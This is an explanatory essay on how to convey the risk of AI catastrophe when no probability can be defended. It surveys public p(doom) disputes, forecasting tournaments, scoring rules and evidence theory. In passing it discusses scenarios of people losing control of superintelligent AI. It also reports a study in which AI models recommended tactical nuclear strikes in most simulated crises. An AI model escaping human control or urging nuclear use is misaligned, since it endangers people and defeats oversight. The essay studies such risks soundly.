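# Communicating the risk of AI catastrophe when no probability can be defended

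## What "nobody knows" can mean

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. None has happened, and specialists disagree about how likely one is. Many people who take the possibility seriously give a personal probability, known in the field as p(doom). Others, including some who are worried, think nobody can justify such a number. Those who hold this view but still think the danger may be real face the awkward task of telling the public about a risk without being able to say how large it is. Research on this task comes mostly from outside AI. Some of it is in decision theory, which studies how people choose, and should choose, when they do not know what will happen. The rest is mostly experiments on how people respond to uncertain information about other hazards.

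### The exchange of September 2026

The dispute over such numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems act in accordance with human goals, publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post on the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to the BBC report used as the source for Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could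 Kill All Humans'* (2026).

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many observers took Hubinger's reply for a communications gaffe or for fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. Headlines changed his estimate. The headline on Maxwell's story left out both "personally" and "greater than". The Fox Business story by McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, has a page title in which a senior official "admits" that the risk is above 10 percent, as if Anthropic had measured it and kept the result quiet.

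Critics answered that the number was not based on data. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign". She also moved Hubinger's deadline forward to 2030. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, came close to agreeing with both sides on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. He called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" (Ball, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*) and also said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026).

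People who agreed that the figure had no measured basis drew very different conclusions. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks, and asks those who work on it to warn the public and explain how things could go wrong, without giving a number. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also found the predictions unscientific, but *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at "0%", which is itself a precise estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he does not really know how worried he ought to be and that, with stakes this high, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

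### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing kinds of ignorance that economists and statisticians have long kept apart. The oldest relevant distinction is between known and unknown probabilities, which the American economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know the probabilities of the outcomes, as with a fair die, and "uncertainty" for those in which they don't. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a person facing Knight's uncertainty as able to list the possible events but not to assign probabilities to them. A passenger on a scheduled flight faces a risk in Knight's sense because, as Shendruk notes, the odds of dying in a crash are based on more than a century of safety data. A passenger on the maiden flight of a new kind of aircraft faces uncertainty, because that aircraft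 has no such record. Similarly, a tester can put the same thousand questions to an existing chatbot and count its mistakes, but has nothing to count for a system that no one has built. In ordinary speech "risk" covers both cases, so calling AI catastrophe a risk does not imply that anyone knows its probability.

Forty years later another American economist, Daniel Ellsberg, used the term "ambiguity" for situations in which the probabilities are unknown or only loosely known. His term usefully allows for degrees. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a new drug that may harm the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how it affects the patient, but at first they don't know how likely it is at a given dose. Each further trial makes that chance less ambiguous. Harm from the AI systems now in use is ambiguous in much the same way. The AI Incident Database, which Shendruk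 cites, holds reports of more than 1,600 events in which such a system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. But people submit the reports by hand, mostly about events that are already public, so any rate of harm calculated from them will be rough.

Deep uncertainty is a more severe form of uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities or even the list of outcomes. A sixteen-year-old who has to pick a trade to live by until 2075 is in roughly the same position, since nobody has a trusted model of the labour market over fifty years and some of the trades do not exist yet. An example for AI is the argument between Hubinger and one of his critics, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill. Hubinger worries that AI systems may soon improve themselves to the point where they endanger humanity. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion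 of fear*, replies that engineering takes action in the physical world as well as intelligence, and that machines have only as much power there as people allow them. The two men have different models of how an AI catastrophe could happen or fail to happen, and better data on the error rates of today's chatbots would not show which model is right.

Whichever of the terms above applies, uncertainty can come from randomness or from ignorance. The result of a coin toss is random before the coin is in the air. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is fixed, and "fifty-fifty" describes only what the speaker doesn't know. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request harmlessly nine times and harmfully the tenth, and testers can measure the rate by repeating the request. Uncertainty about whether today's training methods would keep a system far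 more capable than people under human control comes from ignorance. Repeating tests does little to reduce it, though better understanding might.

Hubinger's 10% mostly reflects ignorance. It measures the strength of his belief, which Gold calls a subjective credence, and not how often worlds like this one end badly. The comparison with the covered coin is imperfect, because the coin has already landed. What AI does to humanity depends partly on decisions that people have yet to make, such as whether to agree to the international treaty to slow AI development that Gowers mentions. "Nobody knows" is therefore true partly because those decisions haven't been made.

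### Four statements in one phrase

Someone who says nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe may be making any of four claims. These claims have different implications, and different evidence would disprove each one.

**The chance lies in a wide range.** A speaker who means this could say, "The chance that AI wipes us out this century is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in five, and the evidence does not narrow it down." (The figures are only for illustration.) This is a fairly bold claim, because the speaker needs grounds for both the lower and the upper limit. Hubinger's statement, "greater than 10%", gave only a lower limit. It fits 11% as well as 99%, which is one reason a headline that gives "10%" misreports him.

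**Experts disagree.** A report could say, "Some specialists think AI will almost certainly kill us all, others think that very unlikely, and they have not settled who is right." This describes what specialists believe, so it can be true even if one camp has excellent evidence. The disagreement is also easy to document. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives both AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that such a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants, summarised by Shendruk, estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, while the highest group median was 4.75%.

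Part of the spread doesn't reflect real disagreement, because people were estimating different things. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, while the participants in the 2022 exercise considered the rest of the century. To report the disagreement truthfully, a speaker has to account for these differences first. The remaining disagreement may be smaller than the list of numbers suggests, but it is unlikely to vanish, since Yampolskiy and LeCun would still be far apart.

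**No method yields a figure.** A speaker could say, "Nobody has a way to work out the chance that AI will kill us, so any number you hear, mine included, is a personal judgement." Scribner makes this claim, writing that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quotes Hinton telling CNN that people who give such estimates are reporting "their gut feeling". The claim is only about the state of knowledge, so the danger could still be large or small. It is also a reason not to give a wide range, since a speaker with no method can't work out the ends of a range either.

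Few speakers keep strictly to "nobody knows". On *Newsnight*, according to 凤凰网, Hinton said that no one knows how to estimate the probability, but also that it would be silly to put it at only 1%. He said the estimate is hard to make because humanity has never dealt with a technology that may soon be more intelligent than people are. That is a reason to distrust any figure, high or low, but it does not exclude 1%. Ruling out low values goes beyond "nobody knows" and requires some other reason, which a listener is entitled to ask for. A month later, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports, he told the *Guardian* that he was not predicting anything with his own figure of 10% to 20%, and had meant to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said people would not get into a car if someone told them it had a 10% chance of overturning. On this account the number is meant as a warning,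 but it looks like an estimate to anyone who has not heard the explanation.

**The possible outcomes cannot all be listed.** A writer who means this could say, "AI could cause a catastrophe in ways that no one has thought of yet, so going through the known dangers will not tell us how much danger there is." Carpenter and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty with advanced AI and call it "radical uncertainty", a term borrowed from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. They sort catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not seen, and those no one has imagined. In medicine, most harms fall into the observed group, but only because the profession spent more than a century building the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count side effects.

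For AI, Carpenter and colleagues point to an exercise that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier weapon, or found some other way of using the model to do harm on a huge scale. The exercise tested only one scenario, so it leaves those questions open, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. They propose that some people write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and losses of each. Repeating this process would gradually move events out of the unimagined group.

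If a list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe is incomplete, adding up the chances of a pandemic, a cyberattack and so on will not give the total risk, because the missing entries count too. A person can still assign a probability to the statement that AI will have killed everyone by 2036, since that statement and its denial cover every possibility. But they cannot build that probability up from parts that others can check.

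All four claims may be true of AI catastrophe at once, but they prompt different questions. A listener who hears that experts disagree will want to know which experts to trust, while one who hears that no method exists may wonder why the speaker is worried.

It is unclear whether hearing "nobody knows" makes people more or less concerned, and whether they take it to mean that the risk is zero. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. Dropping the number might calm those listeners, or it might leave them imagining something worse. The lack of a scientific estimate does not support reading the risk as zero, yet Huang rejected the predictions as unscientific and gave the chance as 0%. A listener with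 no stake in the matter could easily do the same.

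## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can be defended

Two years before Hubinger's post, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a more careful version of the complaint that his figure rested on no data. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that a person may sensibly assign a probability to a unique event, but they object to governments acting on the number when nobody can justify it to the people the policy would restrict, such as companies that want to release their models openly. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in three ways: by counting similar events, by calculating from a trusted theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction by AI.

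### Counting similar events

Most risk estimates start from a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question that their frequency can guide the estimate. A car insurer looks at accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. Choosing a slightly different set of drivers might shift the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

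The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. A reader commenting on *AI might kill everyone*, an essay whose author puts the chance of doom at a few per cent, started from mammals. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in any given decade is about one in 100,000. Starting instead from the other human species that once lived alongside *Homo sapiens*, all of which are extinct, would give a figure close to 100%.

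The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, answers that events often look unique only until someone finds a comparison. When forecasters considered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but they could look at failed negotiations or at withdrawals from other international agreements. *Forecasting AI overview* describes an attempt to do the same for AI, in which the forecaster starts from a baseline of historical catastrophes and extinctions and then adjusts it. This is reasonable, but the adjustment can be huge. Getting from the mammals' one in 100,000 to Hubinger's one in ten means multiplying by 10,000, a factor that doesn't come from counting anything.

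### Calculating from a theory

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out a civilisation, though nobody has seen it happen. They work out how often larger impacts occur from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. An AI catastrophe would depend on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has reliable equations for either.

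Engineers have a partial answer to the problem of estimating the risk of accidents that have never happened. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a nuclear disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to do something similar for AI. In one method, analysts write out the steps of a cyberattack and use historical data to estimate the damage such attacks do without AI. They then ask experts how much a model with certain test scores would help the attacker at each step.

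Most such models treat the steps as independent, which can badly distort the result. Suppose an attack has four steps and each succeeds one time in ten. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds one time in 10,000. If an attacker who gets through the first step always gets through the rest, it succeeds one time in ten. For AI, the figure is probably somewhere between the two, since a model that writes good malware is likely to be good at hiding it too.

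The workshop's participants also worried that analysts can cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many of their totals may be lower bounds. Nobody can check the totals against events the way an insurer checks a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues deal mainly with misuse of AI in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. They cover only part of the danger that people lose control of AI, which has no historical parallel. They defend the models by arguing that two models can give different totals for the damage and still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. That is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't justify quoting their totals to the public as the size of the risk.

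The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four barriers that could each keep AI from destroying humanity: AI may never become extremely powerful, people may ban the research, powerful systems may have harmless goals, or people may detect and disable the dangerous ones. Someone with no idea how likely each barrier is to hold might give each an even chance of failing and multiply, which gives one in sixteen, or about 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the chance of doom under such indifference is higher than one might first suppose, because of how the barriers relate to one another. The 6% also depends on how the analyst divides up the problem, since the same method gives 25% if there are two barriers instead of four.

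Grossi distinguishes this kind of modelling from uncertainty itself, which he thinks affects any estimate in two ways. The first is what philosophers call "option uncertainty", which means not knowing what a choice would lead to, such as whether a ban on AI research would stop the work or drive it underground. The second is "state-space uncertainty", which means having an incomplete list of the possible states of the world. Carpenter and colleagues call this "radical uncertainty".

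An incomplete list also causes problems for the mathematics because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, the standard account lets analysts assign probabilities only to events they can describe and tell apart. The simplest insurance model of catastrophes calculates the total loss in a period as X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use it, an insurer needs some idea of how often the events happen and how large the losses tend to be, which is difficult if nobody knows what the events would look like. Past losses can also mislead anyone who assumes that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a habit the writer Nassim Taleb called the "Lucretius problem".

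As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose detailed scenarios for underwriters to assess. This has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers can answer because the scenario is so specific. But the government did not ask them to estimate the chance that anyone would plant the bomb, and for AI catastrophe, the chance is harder to estimate than the losses.

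### Trusting the forecaster's judgement

A forecaster with neither a reference class nor a theory can still offer a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such judgements "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point out that they vary widely. Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute and summarised by Shendruk. In it, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The table compares the tournament's results with newer figures. The survey of AI researchers comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and the 2026 panel from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The last row gives the view of Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at the AI testing organisation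 METR, as reported by Faisal (2026), *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*.

| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction by AI | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38%; three-quarters at 1% or less |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%; middle 90% from 0% to 70% |
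| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| Nikola Jurkovic, November 2026 | Humanity destroyed or disempowered, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | End of 2030 | About 50% |

Here too, some of the spread comes from differences in the questions. The 2026 panel considered the death of a tenth of humanity, which is a wider category than AI catastrophe as defined here, while Jurkovic counted disempowerment even if nobody dies. His estimate also assumes that nobody slows AI development down, but the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits this condition. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.3% and 50% for the same deadline.

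Definitions can also make a finding sound more alarming than it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. According to the study's announcement, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A "catastrophic outcome" could be a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the finding is less similar to Hubinger's estimate than it sounds.

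Discussion has not resolved the disagreement between the camps. After the tournament, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from opposite sides for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the dispute rested on differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

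Close agreement between estimates would not prove much either. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He doubts that these are independent judgements, since the models have probably learned from published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of a similar problem with human forecasters, who may start from a published median, so that their estimates may converge without new evidence.

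### Forecasters F and G

People might trust a forecaster who cannot explain a probability but has a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor raise two difficulties with this. Skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, success at predicting elections is no reason to believe a forecaster who says aliens will land within a year. A track record is also very little evidence of how well someone estimates tiny probabilities.

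Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, F reports one in a million and G reports 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. G's forecast differs from the true probability for only about one event in a hundred.

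Two common ways to score forecasts are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 1% scores about −0.01 if the event does not happen and about −4.6 if it does. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty for the same forecast is 0.0001 if the event does not happen and about 0.98 if it does. Honest forecasts score best on average under both formulas, so F should eventually have the better score.

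How long this takes depends on G's floor, ε, which here is 0.01. On the questions where the floor matters, F's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Only a fraction ε of all questions are like this, so F's average advantage across all questions is about ε² (one in ten thousand) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (one in a million) under the Brier score. Luck has a far larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the score on a single question at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million forecasts) with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

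These totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so each has their own luck. If they answered the same questions, they would tie on every event above 1%, and luck on those events would cancel out. The same kind of calculation then gives roughly 10/ε², or 100,000 questions under either score, about 1,000 of them with a true probability below 1%. That is a lot of questions but not an absurd number, so Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the case when they call such overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". Their point does hold for smaller floors. If G's floor were one in 10,000, the shared test would need about a billion questions, and some people put the risk of extinction below one in 10,000.

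The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens. Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in ten. Under both scoring rules, they get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. A listener who hears "5%" can't tell that the speaker thinks the risk is as likely to be practically nil as it is to be one in ten.

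Better evidence of skill might come from questions closer to the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones, and a record on these now exists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer forecasting experts to AI experts if one relies on risk estimates at all. Predictions of fast progress are connected to predictions of disaster, though they are not the same. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

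Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute now publish forecasts by leading AI models alongside those of human experts. The models put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 6%, three times the experts' figure. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that such a project can also forecast smaller harms, which people can observe and which may tell them something about the larger ones. The human experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasts like that can eventually be checked against events, but a forecaster who is right about smaller disasters could still be wrong about extinction.

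### What a number does that a word cannot

Forecasters also defend giving numbers for a reason that does not depend on any particular number being right. Someone who calls the risk "small" has made a forecast too, but listeners cannot tell whether they mean 5% or one in a million. When people give numbers instead, they can see where they disagree.

Stating a probability can also expose a contradiction. Someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but also think there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate. The contradiction would be harder to notice if they had said only "very unlikely", "unlikely" and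 "more worrying".

Numbers also let people track changes in opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Newspaper commentary over the same period was divided. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers behind the 2022 tournament, says he wants a record of forecasts about existential risks like the one economists have built by surveying forecasters about inflation since the 1960s.

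Predictions about inflation and the war could soon be checked against events, because inflation figures arrive every month and the war began within weeks. A series of p(doom) estimates would show how opinion was moving, but not whether it was getting closer to the truth. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, thought her p(doom) of 15% made her a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone with a figure about a thousand times lower.

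### Betting odds

Some defenders of p(doom) go further and argue that a rational person must assign probabilities. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a philosophical paper on the case for worrying about AI, appeals to decision theory. The classic argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, uses bets. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and another pays $100 if it does not. Someone willing to pay $30 for the first and $80 for the second can be sold both and will lose $10 whatever happens. To avoid a certain loss, their two prices must add up to $100, and prices that follow this and a few similar rules behave exactly like probabilities.

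Few people have placed such a bet, and nobody could collect on extinction, but the argument also applies to ordinary choices. In explaining why his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wants the profession to work on AI safety, Gowers says that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. A government might turn down a safety programme that costs what it would normally pay to save a million lives. If it cares only about the expected number of people saved, it is acting as though the programme would lower the chance of extinction by less than about one in 8,000, even if it declines to name a probability.

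This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks they can act without judging likelihood, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor. The betting argument tests whether a person's probabilities are consistent, and someone who says 1% and 99% passes as easily as someone who says 90% and 10%. A government needs reasons that its citizens can examine, and consistency alone is not enough. The programme example also yields only a limit, "less than one in 8,000", on how much the programme would help, while p(doom) is the total risk. A policymaker could know the total risk exactly and still not know whether a treaty or a research grant would reduce it.

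### Holding a range

Another answer to the betting argument is that a rational person may have a range of probabilities. Someone whose range runs from 1% to 20% might pay up to $1 for the ticket on catastrophe, refuse to sell it for less than $20, and not trade at prices in between. No bookmaker can trap them into buying a set of tickets that is certain to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules assume each forecaster has a single true belief, but that beliefs about AI extinction are usually wide ranges. If a scoring rule requires such a person to give one figure, they may not really believe it.

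Using a range of probabilities can also lead someone to turn down a certain gain, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed with two bets. The first loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. Yet a person who puts the event's probability anywhere from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet when it is offered, because each has an expected loss at one end of that range. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person would consider both bets together, but this is much harder to do with years of separate decisions about AI than with two bets.

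Someone whose estimate is a range also needs a rule for acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit many possible levels of risk and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the risk could also be high, and asked whether the policies should help in that case too. The objection seems right, because a government that chooses policies that work only at the low end of the range is assuming that the low end is correct.

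### A number, a range or neither

Someone who gives a number has to concede that it is a personal judgement, and that nobody can yet show it to be better than the judgement of informed people whose figures are a hundred times lower. Gold observes that when the speaker runs an alignment team, most listeners will take the figure for an expert estimate anyway. The speaker can at least state what event the figure refers to, by what date, and under what conditions, if any, as Jurkovic did.

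Giving a range avoids the false precision of a single number, but both ends of the range still need justification, which a survey of opinions can't provide. Most AI researchers give estimates between 0% and 70%, but the true risk may lie outside that range. A range that honestly reflects the uncertainty may also be too wide to help anyone decide. If the catastrophe is extinction, a range of 0.1% to 20% implies between eight million and 1.6 billion expected deaths. Evidence theory offers a more formal way to state how much the evidence leaves open, using paired measures called Belief and Plausibility.

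A speaker who gives no probability can still discuss the danger seriously. Gowers, for instance, sorts the arguments into first objections, standard answers and replies to those answers. But the speaker cannot then treat the unknown risk as small. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to breaking their own rule when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, because that is a judgement of probability and needs the same kind of justification they demand from everyone else.

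## Expressing ignorance in numbers: Belief and Plausibility

A speaker without a defensible probability can still describe how much evidence points towards an AI catastrophe and how much points away. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes putting numbers on both. His method comes from evidence theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer set out in full in 1976. Lohn writes that he has yet to see anyone explore it for AI risk.

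### The die with three unseen sides

Lohn introduces the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. They want to know whether the next roll will show a star.

Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief in a star, which is the degree to which the evidence supports it, is 1/6, or about 17%. Two sides definitely have no star, which leaves four that might, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or about 67%. The gap between them, 3/6, is the share of the die that the person has not seen. As they look at more sides, Belief can only rise and Plausibility can only fall, until the two meet at the actual proportion of sides with a star.

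Someone who has seen three sides of the die, one of them with a star, might give a probability of 1/3. This assumes the unseen sides are like the seen ones. If they instead gave each unseen side an even chance of having a star, they would say 5/12, or about 42%. Nothing they know about the die favours either assumption, and Belief and Plausibility can be calculated without making one.

In general, an analyst starts with a total weight of 1 and divides it among sets of outcomes. For the die, 1/6 goes to {star}, 2/6 to {blank} and 3/6 to {star, blank}, which means "one or the other, but the evidence doesn't show which". If m(B) is the weight on a set B, then for any claim A:

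Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies wholly inside A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Ordinary probability is the special case in which all the weight is on single outcomes, so any weight that does not support a claim counts against it. Lohn illustrates the difference with characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The Belief in his guilt is 80%, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, since an unreliable witness can still be right. The Plausibility of his guilt is therefore 100%.

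Evidence about AI often leaves a gap between belief and plausibility. Lohn cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That rate was measured, but it is weak evidence of how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI system.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

A catastrophe either happens or does not, so three numbers are enough to describe someone's judgement. Lohn writes them as [C, N, I], where C is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is certainty that there will be none, and I is ignorance. They add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is C + I.

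Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. As a result, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%. The first triplet describes an expert who knows everything relevant and sees the future as a random draw with one bad outcome in four, while the second describes an expert who has almost no evidence either way. A government that knew its 25% came from the second expert would have much more reason to pay for research before relying on it.

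The figure also depends on the formula. Another convention, which the researcher Philippe Smets advocated, divides ignorance equally among the outcomes, so the probability is C + I/2. The table applies both conventions to the die and to triplets that Lohn uses.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, ignorance left out | Probability, ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
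| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.2505 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.4995 |

Lohn suggests that some worried experts who say 25% may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], with some evidence for catastrophe, none against, and the rest ignorance. His formula converts that to a probability of 100%, and would do the same for [0.001, 0, 0.999]. Splitting ignorance equally also gives an odd result, because total ignorance becomes a 50% chance of catastrophe. Converting a triplet to a probability requires a convention for handling ignorance, and the convention matters most when ignorance is greatest.

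In the last two rows, Lohn explores what might explain the disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together. He puts the groups' probabilities at 25% and 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. He points out that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. If ignorance is split equally between the two outcomes, the same triplets give 50% and 25%, only a twofold difference.

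This is mathematically possible, but Lohn doubts that it describes the real groups. The worried group gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The groups probably differed in Belief as well, but nobody asked them questions that would measure the difference.

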